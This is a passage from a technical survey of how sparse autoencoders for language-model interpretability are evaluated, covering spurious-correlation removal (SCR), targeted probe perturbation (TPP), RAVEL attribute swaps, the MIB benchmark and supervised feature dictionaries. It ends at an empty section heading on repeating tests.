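The final score compares the classifier's accuracy after ablation, $A_{\mathrm{abl}}$, with its accuracy before, $A_{\mathrm{base}}$, and with that of an "oracle" trained directly on the desired concept, $A_{\mathrm{oracle}}$:

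$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is $0.20/0.35 = 0.57$, so ablation closed 57% of the gap. The score is 0 if ablation doesn't change accuracy and negative if ablation lowers it.

The test works only if the biased classifier uses both profession and gender, since removing gender can't help a classifier that already ignores it. Half the balanced biographies describe female professors or male nurses, and for each of these the classifier's answer matches either the profession or the gender, but not both, so its accuracies on profession and gender can add up to at most 1.5. The researchers had to adjust the training to get a classifier that used both, because with large training batches the one for Gemma-2-2B hardly picked up gender.

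Even then, the two language models behaved differently. Classifiers on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, so the researchers ablated gender to improve profession accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, they relied mostly on profession, so the researchers did the reverse. The best results from any SAE were:

| Model and professions | Concept ablated | Accuracy on that concept | Accuracy on the other concept |
|---|---|---|---|
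| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | Gender | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | Gender | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | Profession | 0.86 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.83 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | Profession | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.94 |

The Gemma-2-2B experiments still test whether an SAE separates the two concepts, but nobody would want this repair in practice, because it turns a fairly good profession classifier into a gender classifier. SAEBench depends less on any one pair because it averages over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews. For the Amazon pairs, the unwanted cue is the sentiment of the review.

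### Removing one class out of several

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs only one label per text, whereas SCR needs two. The label can take several values, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. Researchers train a yes-or-no probe for each profession, ablate the latents with the highest attribution scores for one of the probes, say dentist, and measure how accurate all five probes still are. Here they keep the sign of the attribution score, so they select only latents that push the dentist probe towards "yes".

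Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$ before ablation, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$. SAEBench's appendix gives the score as

$$\operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_{i,j} - A_j) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_{i,j} - A_j)$$

Taken literally, this formula has the wrong sign. Both differences are negative when accuracy falls, so an SAE that separated the classes well would get a negative score, although the text treats high scores as good. The 2024 paper has the same signs but takes maximums instead of means. In practice, SAEBench counts drops in accuracy as positive numbers:

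$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If accuracy drops by 0.30 on average for the target class and by 0.04 for the others, the score is $0.30 - 0.04 = 0.26$. The printed formula would give −0.26.

A results file on Hugging Face for a Gemma-2-2B Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents confirms the convention. With 50 latents ablated, the average drop was 0.349 for target classes and 0.201 for the others, and the reported score is the difference, 0.148.

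The two drops are more informative than their difference. A large drop for the target suggests completeness, and a small drop for the others suggests isolation. The same file shows how much both depend on the dataset and on the number of latents ablated:

| Latents ablated | Professions: target drop | Professions: other drop | Professions: TPP | Products: target drop | Products: other drop | Products: TPP |
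|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.364 | 0.179 | 0.185 | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.455 | 0.367 | 0.088 | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.209 |
| 500 | 0.469 | 0.402 | 0.068 | 0.421 | 0.092 | 0.329 |

For professions, ablating five latents does most of the possible damage to the target probe, and ablating more mainly harms the probes for other professions. For product categories, ablating five latents has almost no effect, while ablating 500 nearly destroys the target probe and does little other harm. This SAE seems to separate professions better than products with 5 latents ablated, but products better than professions with 50.

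There is no obviously right number of latents to remove. The 2024 paper raised the number until SAEs differed significantly, and the larger model needed more. SAEBench's main results use 20, few enough for a person to inspect by hand. Comparisons between SAE designs gave similar results for numbers from 5 to 50, but not for 500.

### Evidence from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

If SCR and TPP measure quality, trained SAEs should score higher than untrained ones, and designs that people consider better should usually score higher too. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) checked both. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, with up to 50 latents ablated, TopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (which give each latent its own firing threshold) beat plain ReLU SAEs on both tests. SCR scores were highest at an L0 of 20–100.

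Scores also rose on average during training, mostly early on. SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score in the first tenth of training. TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final TPP score in the same period, while ReLU SAEs took about three times as long.

In the original SHIFT setting on Pythia-70M, a single TopK SAE at layer 4 raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for the collection of ReLU SAEs that Marks and colleagues used. Latents at the embedding are therefore not essential, although those at layer 4 could still respond mostly to gendered words.

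Some results for TPP are harder to explain. An untrained ReLU SAE did relatively well when no judge filtered its latents, perhaps because about 9,000 of them were active at once. SAEBench later found that TPP favoured dense SAEs, with an L0 above 400, whereas SCR did not. SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights also scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing these scores, because probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy. But a lower starting point leaves less room for accuracy to fall, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score. On SCR, SAEs trained on the real model scored much better, as expected.

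The 2024 paper also tested a version closer to SHIFT, in which a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, replaced the person. For each latent, this judge saw the five texts that activated it most and the five tokens it promoted most, and rated its relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers measured the judge's agreement with their own labels by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

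Here $p_o$ is how often the two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.44 would mean the raters agreed 72% of the time. This agreement is modest, and it might be lower on new latents, because the researchers had already refined the judge's instructions using 60 latents they had labelled themselves. The judge also tended to miss related latents, so the researchers counted any rating of 1 or more as related.

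Filtering with the judge made little difference to how SAEs compared. Scores with and without it correlated at 0.81 for SHIFT and 0.88 for TPP, and SAEBench leaves the judge out to save money. The correlations support that decision, but they are weak evidence that either version measures the right thing. If the judge approves most of the selected latents, both versions ablate nearly the same ones and will agree even if neither measures the right thing.

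### Why wider autoencoders score worse

In SAEBench, SCR scores for most designs fell as width rose from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents with the number of ablated latents held fixed, but scores for Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. The Gemma Scope SAEs also did worse at larger widths on both SCR and TPP.

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting makes ablating a fixed number of latents less effective in wider SAEs. Suppose a narrow SAE spreads gender evenly over 10 latents and a wide one spreads it over 40. Ablating 20 latents can remove all of it from the narrow SAE but only half from the wide one. Matryoshka SAEs might avoid this because their nested blocks encourage them to keep general concepts whole.

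They also considered a simpler explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE. To check, they compared widths of 16,000 and 65,000 at every ablation size from 5 to 500, and most designs still did worse at the larger width. ReLU SAEs improved with width in this comparison, though their scores remained the lowest.

The share explanation depends on splitting, because a smaller share matters only if the wider SAE uses more latents for gender. If the wider SAE only added latents for unrelated subjects, its gender latents would stay the same, and removing the same 20 would take out just as much gender information.

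Measurements by Chanin, who advises against using SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs, allow a closer look at two Gemma Scope SAEs from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over five runs, their SCR scores were:

| Latents ablated | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The wider SAE needs about 50 ablated latents to match what the narrower one achieves with 20, and at 100 the gap between them is gone. We would expect this if the wider SAE spreads each concept over more latents. The narrower SAE's score falls after 50, presumably because further ablations start to remove the concept that the classifier should keep. However, a comparison of two SAEs isn't enough to confirm that width explains the difference, especially as they may also differ in sparsity.

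When the gap persists at every ablation size, as it did for most of the SAEBench designs, poor isolation is a likely cause, and absorption could produce it. If the "actress" latent has absorbed the "female" direction, the general latent for women doesn't activate on that word. Ablating the general latent then leaves the gender information in place, while ablating "actress" removes the profession too, so no number of ablated latents removes gender alone. Insufficient training may also contribute, because the SAEBench SAEs were all trained on the same amount of text and wider ones may need more.

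### Comparison with supervised erasure

An SCR score of 1 means that the repaired classifier does as well as one trained on the right labels. Erasure alone may not be able to achieve that, because even after gender is completely erased, the biased classifier still has whatever weights for profession it learned while relying heavily on gender. We therefore can't tell whether 0.57 is close to the best that erasure could do.

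A method that erases gender using labels would supply the missing reference. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the natural choice, because, as *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains, it provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting the concept while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept that a single number $y$ describes, such as 0 for men and 1 for women, it replaces each activation $x$ with

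$$x - \bigl(v \cdot (x-\mu)\bigr)\,\sigma, \qquad \text{where } v = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}{\sigma \cdot \Sigma^{-1}\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\sigma$ lists the covariance of each coordinate with $y$. The scaling of $v$ makes $v \cdot \sigma$ equal to 1, so after the replacement the covariance with $y$ is

$$\sigma - (v \cdot \sigma)\,\sigma = 0$$

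and no coordinate, or weighted sum of coordinates, varies linearly with gender any more.

LEACE thus guarantees completeness, at least against linear probes on the data used to fit it. It doesn't guarantee isolation, because a change to the activations that is small overall can still damage a particular concept. A related method, SPLINCE, targets isolation by also preserving the covariance between the activations and the task that the classifier should still perform, according to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026).

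The 2024 paper mentions LEACE as background but doesn't compare SAEs with it, on the grounds that its aim was to evaluate SAEs, not to improve concept erasure. But the comparison matters more for SCR than for SHIFT. Marks and colleagues point out that supervised erasure needs labelled data in which the wanted and unwanted cues don't always occur together. If we fitted LEACE to male professors and female nurses only, it would erase profession along with gender, because the two labels are identical in that data. SHIFT avoids this problem because a person can tell a pronoun latent from a nursing latent without any such data. SCR loses this advantage when it uses a gender probe to choose the latents, because anyone who can train that probe on suitable data could fit LEACE to the same data.

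LEACE doing better would not show that the SAE had failed to find gender, for the same reason that a dense probe's higher accuracy doesn't. But someone who has gender labels and only wants to remove gender would have little reason to use the SAE. If ablating 20 latents came close to LEACE, that would be good evidence that the SAE had isolated gender without training on gender labels.

### Whether the model has lost the concept

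SCR and TPP measure only the effect on a probe, because the altered activations go straight to it and the rest of the language model never runs on them. This makes the tests fast. After some initial setup, SCR takes about six minutes per SAE and TPP takes about two. But a high score doesn't show that the model would stop using gender when it writes about a nurse.

The score also doesn't show that the information is gone from the activations. Both tests apply a probe trained before the ablation, and a new probe might find gender in directions that the old one ignored. Elazar and colleagues guarded against this by training new probes until none succeeded. SHIFT's optional last step is a partial check of the same kind. Marks and colleagues trained the repaired classifier further on the biased data, where gender was still a perfect cue, and its gender accuracy stayed at 52%. The classifier could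 have relearned gender from this data, but by then it could also do well by relying on profession.

A model may also rebuild a concept after researchers erase it. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) describes using LEACE to erase a measure of how spread out an object in the sky appears. After a single attention step, a linear probe could read the property nearly as well as without the erasure. This was not a language model, but a language model's later layers could similarly recover gender from the related information that remains.

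When Fereidouni and colleagues removed a concept from a language model, they measured the fall in accuracy and confidence on that concept. They also recorded perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting text. Removing concepts through SAE latents was more selective than removing them through the model's neurons. They also tested suppressing a latent only at the activation levels typical of the unwanted concept, instead of zeroing the whole latent. In their tests on DeepSeek-R1, this did the least damage to text prediction on all but one dataset.

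## Changing one known attribute and leaving the others alone

Removal tests measure the effect on a probe, whereas attribute-change tests measure the effect on how the language model completes a sentence. Researchers replace the values of latents with the values those latents take for a different input, rather than setting them to zero. The model should then give the answer that fits the copied attribute, while its other answers stay the same.

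### The Paris and Tokyo swap

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, built from facts anyone can look up. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of 3,552 cities, it lists the country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Researchers generally keep only the questions the model answers correctly before the edit, so they can attribute any later mistake to the edit.

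To test whether an SAE isolates a city's continent, they:

1. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and, separately, on "Tokyo is a large city", and record the activation at the last token of each city's name.
2. Encode both activations with the SAE.
3. Overwrite the chosen continent latents for Paris with their values for Tokyo, leaving the other latents alone.
4. Decode the result, put it into the first run in place of the Paris activation, and let the model continue.

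If these latents encode the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". The researchers repeat the swap on "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

The cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute $A$ that the model answers with Tokyo's value. The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes $B$ that it still answers with Paris's value, averaged over those attributes. If there are $K$ attributes in all,

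$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr(\text{answer about } A = A_{\text{Tokyo}})$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Pr(\text{answer about } B = B_{\text{Paris}})$$

$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\bigr]$$

An edit that changes nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while an edit that replaces all of the model's information about Paris has the reverse. Both average 0.5, so an average near 0.5 is not evidence that a method separates the attributes. These trivial edits score even higher on pairs of cities that share an attribute, because the old and new answers are then the same.

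A perfect isolation score may be impossible. Huang and colleagues tried five supervised methods on Llama2-7B, including one trained to isolate attributes, and none could fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude, though language and continent were separable. Changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French is therefore one of the harder cases. A poor isolation score on it may be due to how the model stores these facts rather than to the SAE.

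### Choosing which latents to swap

The result also depends on how researchers pick the latents. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the latents, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and swapped the latents that kept a sizeable weight. Their SAE scored 48.6% on unseen entities, compared with 52.2% for a selection of the activation's own coordinates and 60.1% for their best supervised method. Part of the SAE's deficit may arise because they chose the coordinates by training on swaps, but chose the latents using a classifier trained only to predict the attribute.

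Later studies learn a mask for every method in the same way. Each latent $i$ gets a trainable number $m_i$, which sets how far its value moves from Paris to Tokyo:

$$z_i' = (1-s_i)\,z_i^{\text{Paris}} + s_i\,z_i^{\text{Tokyo}}, \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m_i/T}}$$

Training adjusts the $m_i$ so that the model gives the desired answers, and gradually lowers the temperature $T$ until every $s_i$ is close to 0 or 1. Each latent is then either swapped or not, and the same latents are swapped for every pair of cities.

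Karvonen and colleagues use such a mask in SAEBench. They train it on 7,000 examples, half rewarding it for changing the target attribute and half for preserving another, and test it on 3,000 more. The test covers three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. A supervised method that learns its own directions scores 0.87, which is a more realistic standard than a perfect 1.

As with TPP, scores tended to be higher above an L0 of 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent. To keep fewer latents active, an SAE might use a single "Paris" latent for the country, continent and language together, and swapping that latent would change all three. SAEBench's comparisons between designs don't establish how much training contributes, and Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs could match trained ones on this test.

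### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) applies masks to four public SAEs. It tests only two attributes, country and continent, on 40 cities that have single-token names and whose country and continent GPT-2 small correctly identifies. Because GPT-2 small is a weak model, each prompt includes five solved examples.

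Their baseline was a mask on individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. The upper reference was distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that rotates the activation space until swapping some of the rotated coordinates changes one attribute and preserves the other. These are the disentangle scores, in percent:

| What the researchers swapped | Layer 1, new country | Layer 1, new continent | Layer 5, new country | Layer 5, new continent |
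|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Original coordinates | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

The OpenAI SAE, a TopK design, scored 1–2 points above the original coordinates at layer 1 and 2–3 points below them at layer 5. The other three SAEs scored well below the original coordinates. The DAS scores show that GPT-2 small represents country and continent in separable directions, so the SAEs' low scores can't be due to the two being inseparable in the model.

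The baseline may barely separate country from continent. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the coordinates. The country answer was then right 96% of the time, but the continent stayed right only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12% of the coordinates, and the country stayed right 97% of the time while the continent answer was right 48% of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger used 1,600 swaps for each attribute, which is the number of ordered pairs that 40 cities can form, including each city with itself. If nearly half of those pairs share a continent, swapping the whole activation would do about as well at changing the country, and changing nothing would do about as well at changing the continent. A score in the low 70s would then be close to what these two trivial methods achieve, and matching it would be a weaker result than it sounds.

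The SAE scores also combine errors from the swap with errors from reconstruction. Decoding the latents replaces the original activation with an imperfect reconstruction, which can make the model lose facts even without a swap. With the OpenAI SAE's layer-5 reconstruction and no swap, the model kept about 88% of its knowledge of the cities. After the country swap, its country answers were also right 88% of the time, compared with 97% when the swap used the original coordinates. On continents, the SAE was slightly ahead, at 53% against 49%. Poor reconstruction could therefore account for the SAE's whole deficit at that layer.

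Researchers could try to fix this by adding the reconstruction error back, as the removal tests do. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding it back often lowered the disentangle score by about 0.02, so they left it out. The error comes from the Paris activation, so it may well carry some of the facts the swap is meant to change.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

GPT-2 small is an old model, and better SAEs for larger models might do better. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. One of the benchmark's two tracks asks methods to find the part of an activation that carries a known variable. Its version of RAVEL covers a city's continent, country and language, and half of the questions ask about the attribute that the swap targets.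 These are the accuracies at each method's best layer, in percent:

| What the researchers swapped | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Original coordinates, with a mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE latents, with a mask | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
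| Whole activation | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

SAE latents beat the original coordinates by one point on two of the six tests and did worse on the other four. For countries on Gemma, they did slightly worse than swapping the whole activation. Averaged over layers, they did worse than the original coordinates on all six tests.

On these attributes, the public SAEs separated concepts no better than the coordinates did, although an SAE is supposed to separate concepts that the coordinates mix. SAE latents could still be easier to understand than a mask over the coordinates, which may include hundreds of numbers with no individual meaning.

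The same track includes variables from small reasoning tasks. One is the position of the correct answer in the list of options for multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. SAE latents reached 65% on Gemma-2-2B at the best layer, compared with 84% for the original coordinates. Another is the carried 1 in two-digit addition. No method did better than chance on Gemma, and the researchers suggest that the models may not use this variable, even though its correct value is known for every sum.

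Later work has raised the supervised scores that SAEs are compared against, but has not added new SAE results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. One team entered this track, with two methods that extend DAS with nonlinear functions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler one reached 89% for continent, 79% for country and 79% for language, which widened the gap to the SAEs to between 17 and 22 points. However, Arad and colleagues warn that methods this flexible may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, just as a powerful probe can memorize labels. More recently, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) used RAVEL's protocol to score a new method.

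### Mary, John and the averaging formula

DAS finds directions that work, but it doesn't say what a good dictionary of individual features would look like. Makelov and colleagues built one for a task in which they knew every relevant variable. In indirect object identification, GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence for the purposes of the task:

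- the indirect object, the name that occurs once (Mary)
- the subject, the name that occurs twice (John)
- the order, meaning whether the indirect object or the subject comes first

In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small solves the task. Some of its attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, detect the repeated name. Others pass on that name and its position. "Name mover" heads then copy Mary rather than John to the end of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore knew where in the model to look for each attribute.

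They computed the feature for each value by averaging. The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{i,v} = \operatorname{mean}(x \mid a_i = v) - \bar{x}$$

Here $a_i$ is an attribute and $v$ one of its values. The reconstruction adds one feature for each attribute to the overall average:

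$$\hat{x} = \bar{x} + u_{\text{object}} + u_{\text{subject}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Averaging works here because the attributes vary independently. Sentences with Mary as the indirect object include every subject and both orders, so the contributions of subject and order cancel. Suppose Mary came first in three-quarters of these sentences, while the two orders were equally common overall. If $h$ is the contribution of "indirect object first" and $-h$ that of the opposite order, Mary's average would include an extra $\tfrac{3}{4}h - \tfrac{1}{4}h = \tfrac{1}{2}h$, and her feature would partly encode order. For such data, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the features together by least squares.

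The formula also gives a sensible result when an attribute is missing from the activations. If no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than guessing, the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute, so with enough data the attribute's features shrink to zero.

To change the indirect object from Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's feature and adds Anna's:

$$x' = x - u_{\text{object, Mary}} + u_{\text{object, Anna}}$$

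### Sufficiency, control and interpretability

Makelov and colleagues ran the same three tests on these supervised dictionaries and on two sets of SAEs, one trained on sentences from the task and the other on general web text.

The first test is whether the reconstruction contains the information the model uses for the task. To measure sufficiency, the researchers replace each activation with $\hat{x}$ and check how much more likely the model still is to predict Mary than John. To measure necessity, they replace each activation with the average plus the reconstruction error, $\bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$. If the error contains nothing useful for the task, performance should fall as far as it does with $\bar{x}$ alone. The supervised dictionaries did well on both measures, the task-trained SAEs did clearly worse, and the general SAEs did worse still.

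The control test measures how many latents one must change to edit an attribute. For each sentence, the researchers take a second one that differs only in that attribute and has activation $x_t$. A search then removes latents from the original activation and adds latents from the second, changing at most $k$ in total, to bring the result as close as possible to $x_t$. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same word as it would if $x_t$ completely replaced the original activation.

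This procedure is a less strict test of SAEs than RAVEL. A RAVEL mask has to use the same latents for every city, whereas this search can pick different latents for every sentence, and they don't have to be interpretable.

Supervised edits, which remove one feature and add another, gave the same prediction as the complete replacement more than 80% of the time in every case. With 2, 4 or 6 feature changes, the task-trained SAEs could edit the order and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Their most successful edits also removed a larger part of the reconstruction than the supervised edits did. Results for the subject are harder to interpret, because leaving the activation alone often gives the same prediction as replacing it.

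The general SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect. Most of them had only 2 to 12 active latents on ordinary text, so this many changes can remove nearly all of the original reconstruction, which is closer to replacing the activation than to changing one attribute.

As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with decoder directions fixed at random values. The control SAEs did much worse than the ordinary task-trained SAEs, which shows that the test can detect useful directions. But they did about as well as the general SAEs. The researchers had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so this result may reflect those particular SAEs more than the method.

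The interpretability test used the F1 score to measure how well the sentences on which each latent fires match those with a known attribute. It also allowed combinations of attributes, such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first", and groups of up to 10 names (30 for the general SAEs). The SAEs did better here. Both the task-trained and the general SAEs had many latents with clear interpretations, which were consistent with what Wang and colleagues had found about each attention head. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and deleting them caused much of the performance loss that removing all the task information would cause.

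An SAE's latents can therefore be recognisable to people and affect the model's output without providing a simple way to change one attribute alone. Recognisable latents may be enough for monitoring a model, but correcting a single belief also requires a way to change it without changing others.

### A weaker attribute that the SAE misses

Makelov and colleagues found a more specific fault, which they call feature occlusion, in one name mover head. The head's query, the vector that determines which tokens it attends to, represents both the indirect object and the subject, and ablating either changes the model's preference between the names by a similar amount. Yet the task-trained SAEs consistently learned latents for individual indirect objects and very few for individual subjects, across a wide range of widths and sparsity penalties.

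The supervised features suggested a cause, because those for the indirect object were slightly longer than those for the subject. To test whether length mattered, the researchers shrank the stronger attribute before training new SAEs:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,u_{\text{object}}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the activation is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ the indirect-object feature is completely removed. As $\alpha$ increased, the number of subject names with a latent of their own (an F1 of at least 0.5) rose steadily. The subject information was in the activations from the start, and the SAEs captured more of it once the competing attribute was weaker. A toy model with random features of similar lengths showed the same pattern.

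A simplified calculation shows how the sparsity penalty can magnify a small difference in length. If an SAE has no latent for a feature of length $r$, the squared error is $r^2$. A latent that fires at strength $c$ costs $(r-c)^2 + \lambda c$ instead, which is lowest at $c = r - \lambda/2$, so the latent saves

$$r^2 - \left(\lambda r - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(r - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

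With $\lambda = 1.6$, a latent lowers the loss by 0.04 for a feature of length 1 but only 0.01 for a feature of length 0.9, so a 10% difference in length produces a fourfold difference in loss reduction. This can't be the whole explanation, since the effect is much smaller at low penalties and occlusion appeared across many settings.

Unlike absorption, occlusion leaves most values of the attribute with no good latent. It is also hard to notice without labels, because the latents the SAE did learn look fine.

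### Two values and ten latents

In the same query, the task-trained SAEs split the order attribute, which has only two values, across ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with the same order. The groups hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no meaning in them. This over-splitting is worse than the split between "l" and "L", where each part has an obvious description.

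Overfitting to quirks of the training sentences can't fully explain the split, because SAEs with different random starting points or different training sentences learned order latents that resembled each other more than chance would predict. In a toy model with points drawn from two round clouds, one for each value, an SAE with enough randomly initialised latents reached a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one latent per cloud. Such an example exists for any sparsity penalty, even with unlimited data. The training objective can therefore favor the less readable solution, as it can with absorption.

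Makelov and colleagues don't conclude that every such split is a mistake. A two-valued attribute may not be part of the sparsest description of the activations, even if people find it natural.

### SAGE and larger models

This approach takes a lot of preparation. Makelov and colleagues relied on earlier research to know where GPT-2 small processes each attribute, and they trained a separate SAE for every location they tested. Venhoff and colleagues designed SAGE to avoid both requirements.

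SAGE finds the locations automatically. It compares pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimates how much the model's preference would change if one attention head received another head's output from the second prompt. The estimate multiplies the change in that output by the average of the gradients on the two prompts, which avoids rerunning the model for every connection. SAGE averages the estimates over 250 pairs and checks the highest-scoring connections by ablating them. It then computes supervised features with Makelov and colleagues' method, but lets each feature's strength vary between prompts.

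Venhoff and colleagues reuse existing residual stream SAEs, which saves the large amount of computation needed to train new ones. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so a good SAE for that stream should have latents for anything important that the head writes. SAGE takes the latents active in the stream, keeps those whose decoder directions align best with the head's output, and fits their strengths by least squares. The SAE's encoder therefore only determines which latents are available, and the fitted strengths can be negative, unlike a latent's real activations. As a result, the scores mainly reflect the decoder directions, and the SAE might do worse with its own activations.

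On the indirect object task, the supervised features reached over 90% edit success without any prior knowledge of the circuit. Editing the subject or the order with the SAEs had little effect, even with 16 changes. The supervised features also reached over 80% on Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B in an induction task, in which the model has to continue a pattern of names from earlier in the prompt.

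The SAEs' most encouraging result was on Gemma-2-2B. For one of the names, the success rate rose from 0% with no changes to 40–50% with 16 changes. With two changes, the SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded on 25% of the prompts and the one with 16,000 on about 5%. Wider SAEs did worse at removing gender, but here the labels are individual names, and a wider SAE is more likely to have a latent for each one.

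SAGE has not yet shown that the approach works on large models. The largest model Venhoff and colleagues tested is Gemma-2-2B, and both tasks use short prompts in which a few attributes determine the answer. Someone still has to choose those attributes, and automating the search for locations doesn't help with tasks where nobody knows which attributes to choose.

### What a supervised reference proves

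Results from DAS and from a supervised dictionary support different conclusions. In GPT-2 small, changing the country with DAS required 76% of its rotated coordinates at layer 1. The high DAS score shows that country and continent are separable, but it doesn't show that a few directions are enough to describe them. An SAE could score lower than DAS because the model has no sparse description of these facts.

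The dictionary for indirect objects describes each activation with three features, preserves most of what the model needs, and lets us change an attribute by exchanging one feature for another. A good sparse description therefore exists for this task, at least at the locations Makelov and colleagues tested, but their SAEs did not learn one that worked as well.

It doesn't follow that the model has only this description, or that an SAE should have found this one. Suppose an SAE described the same sentences by the first name, the second name, and which of the two is repeated. These three facts determine the indirect object, the subject and the order, and the reverse is also true. The two descriptions would make different edits look easy:

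| Edit to "Mary and John … John" | Changes with object, subject and order | Changes with first name, second name and which is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary … John" | 2 | 6 |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | 6 | 2 |

Each altered attribute counts as two changes because one feature is removed and another replaces it. The first edit alters one attribute, the order, in the first description and all three attributes in the second. The second edit does the reverse. In a test limited to changes of order, the second description would need three times as many feature changes as the first, even if it reconstructed the activations equally well.

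The sufficiency test can rule out some alternatives. For example, a head that copies the indirect object needs to represent that name regardless of its position, which a sum of first-name and second-name features can't do. Makelov and colleagues also tried a richer set of attributes, and the resulting features were close to combinations of the original ones. This is mild evidence for their original choice, but they accept that fundamentally different sets of attributes could fit the model's computation just as well.

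## Do the scores track the quality of the autoencoder?

Researchers decide which SAE designs to develop partly from differences of a few hundredths in these scores. Even when the labels are good, such a difference can mislead them, because the score might change when the test is repeated or might depend on something other than how well the latents match the model's features. Three checks can expose these problems. Repeating a test on the same SAE should give the same score. An SAE's score should rise as it trains. Better SAEs should score higher on artificial activations, where researchers know every feature.

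Chanin applied all three checks to SAEBench in May 2026. The audit covered sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after its publication. Sae-probes uses 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, while the original uses five. It also tunes each probe's penalty on large weights by cross-validation, which tests several values on examples held back from training. The audit left out absorption, which is meant to diagnose one particular fault rather than measure overall quality.

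### Repeating a test on the same autoencoder

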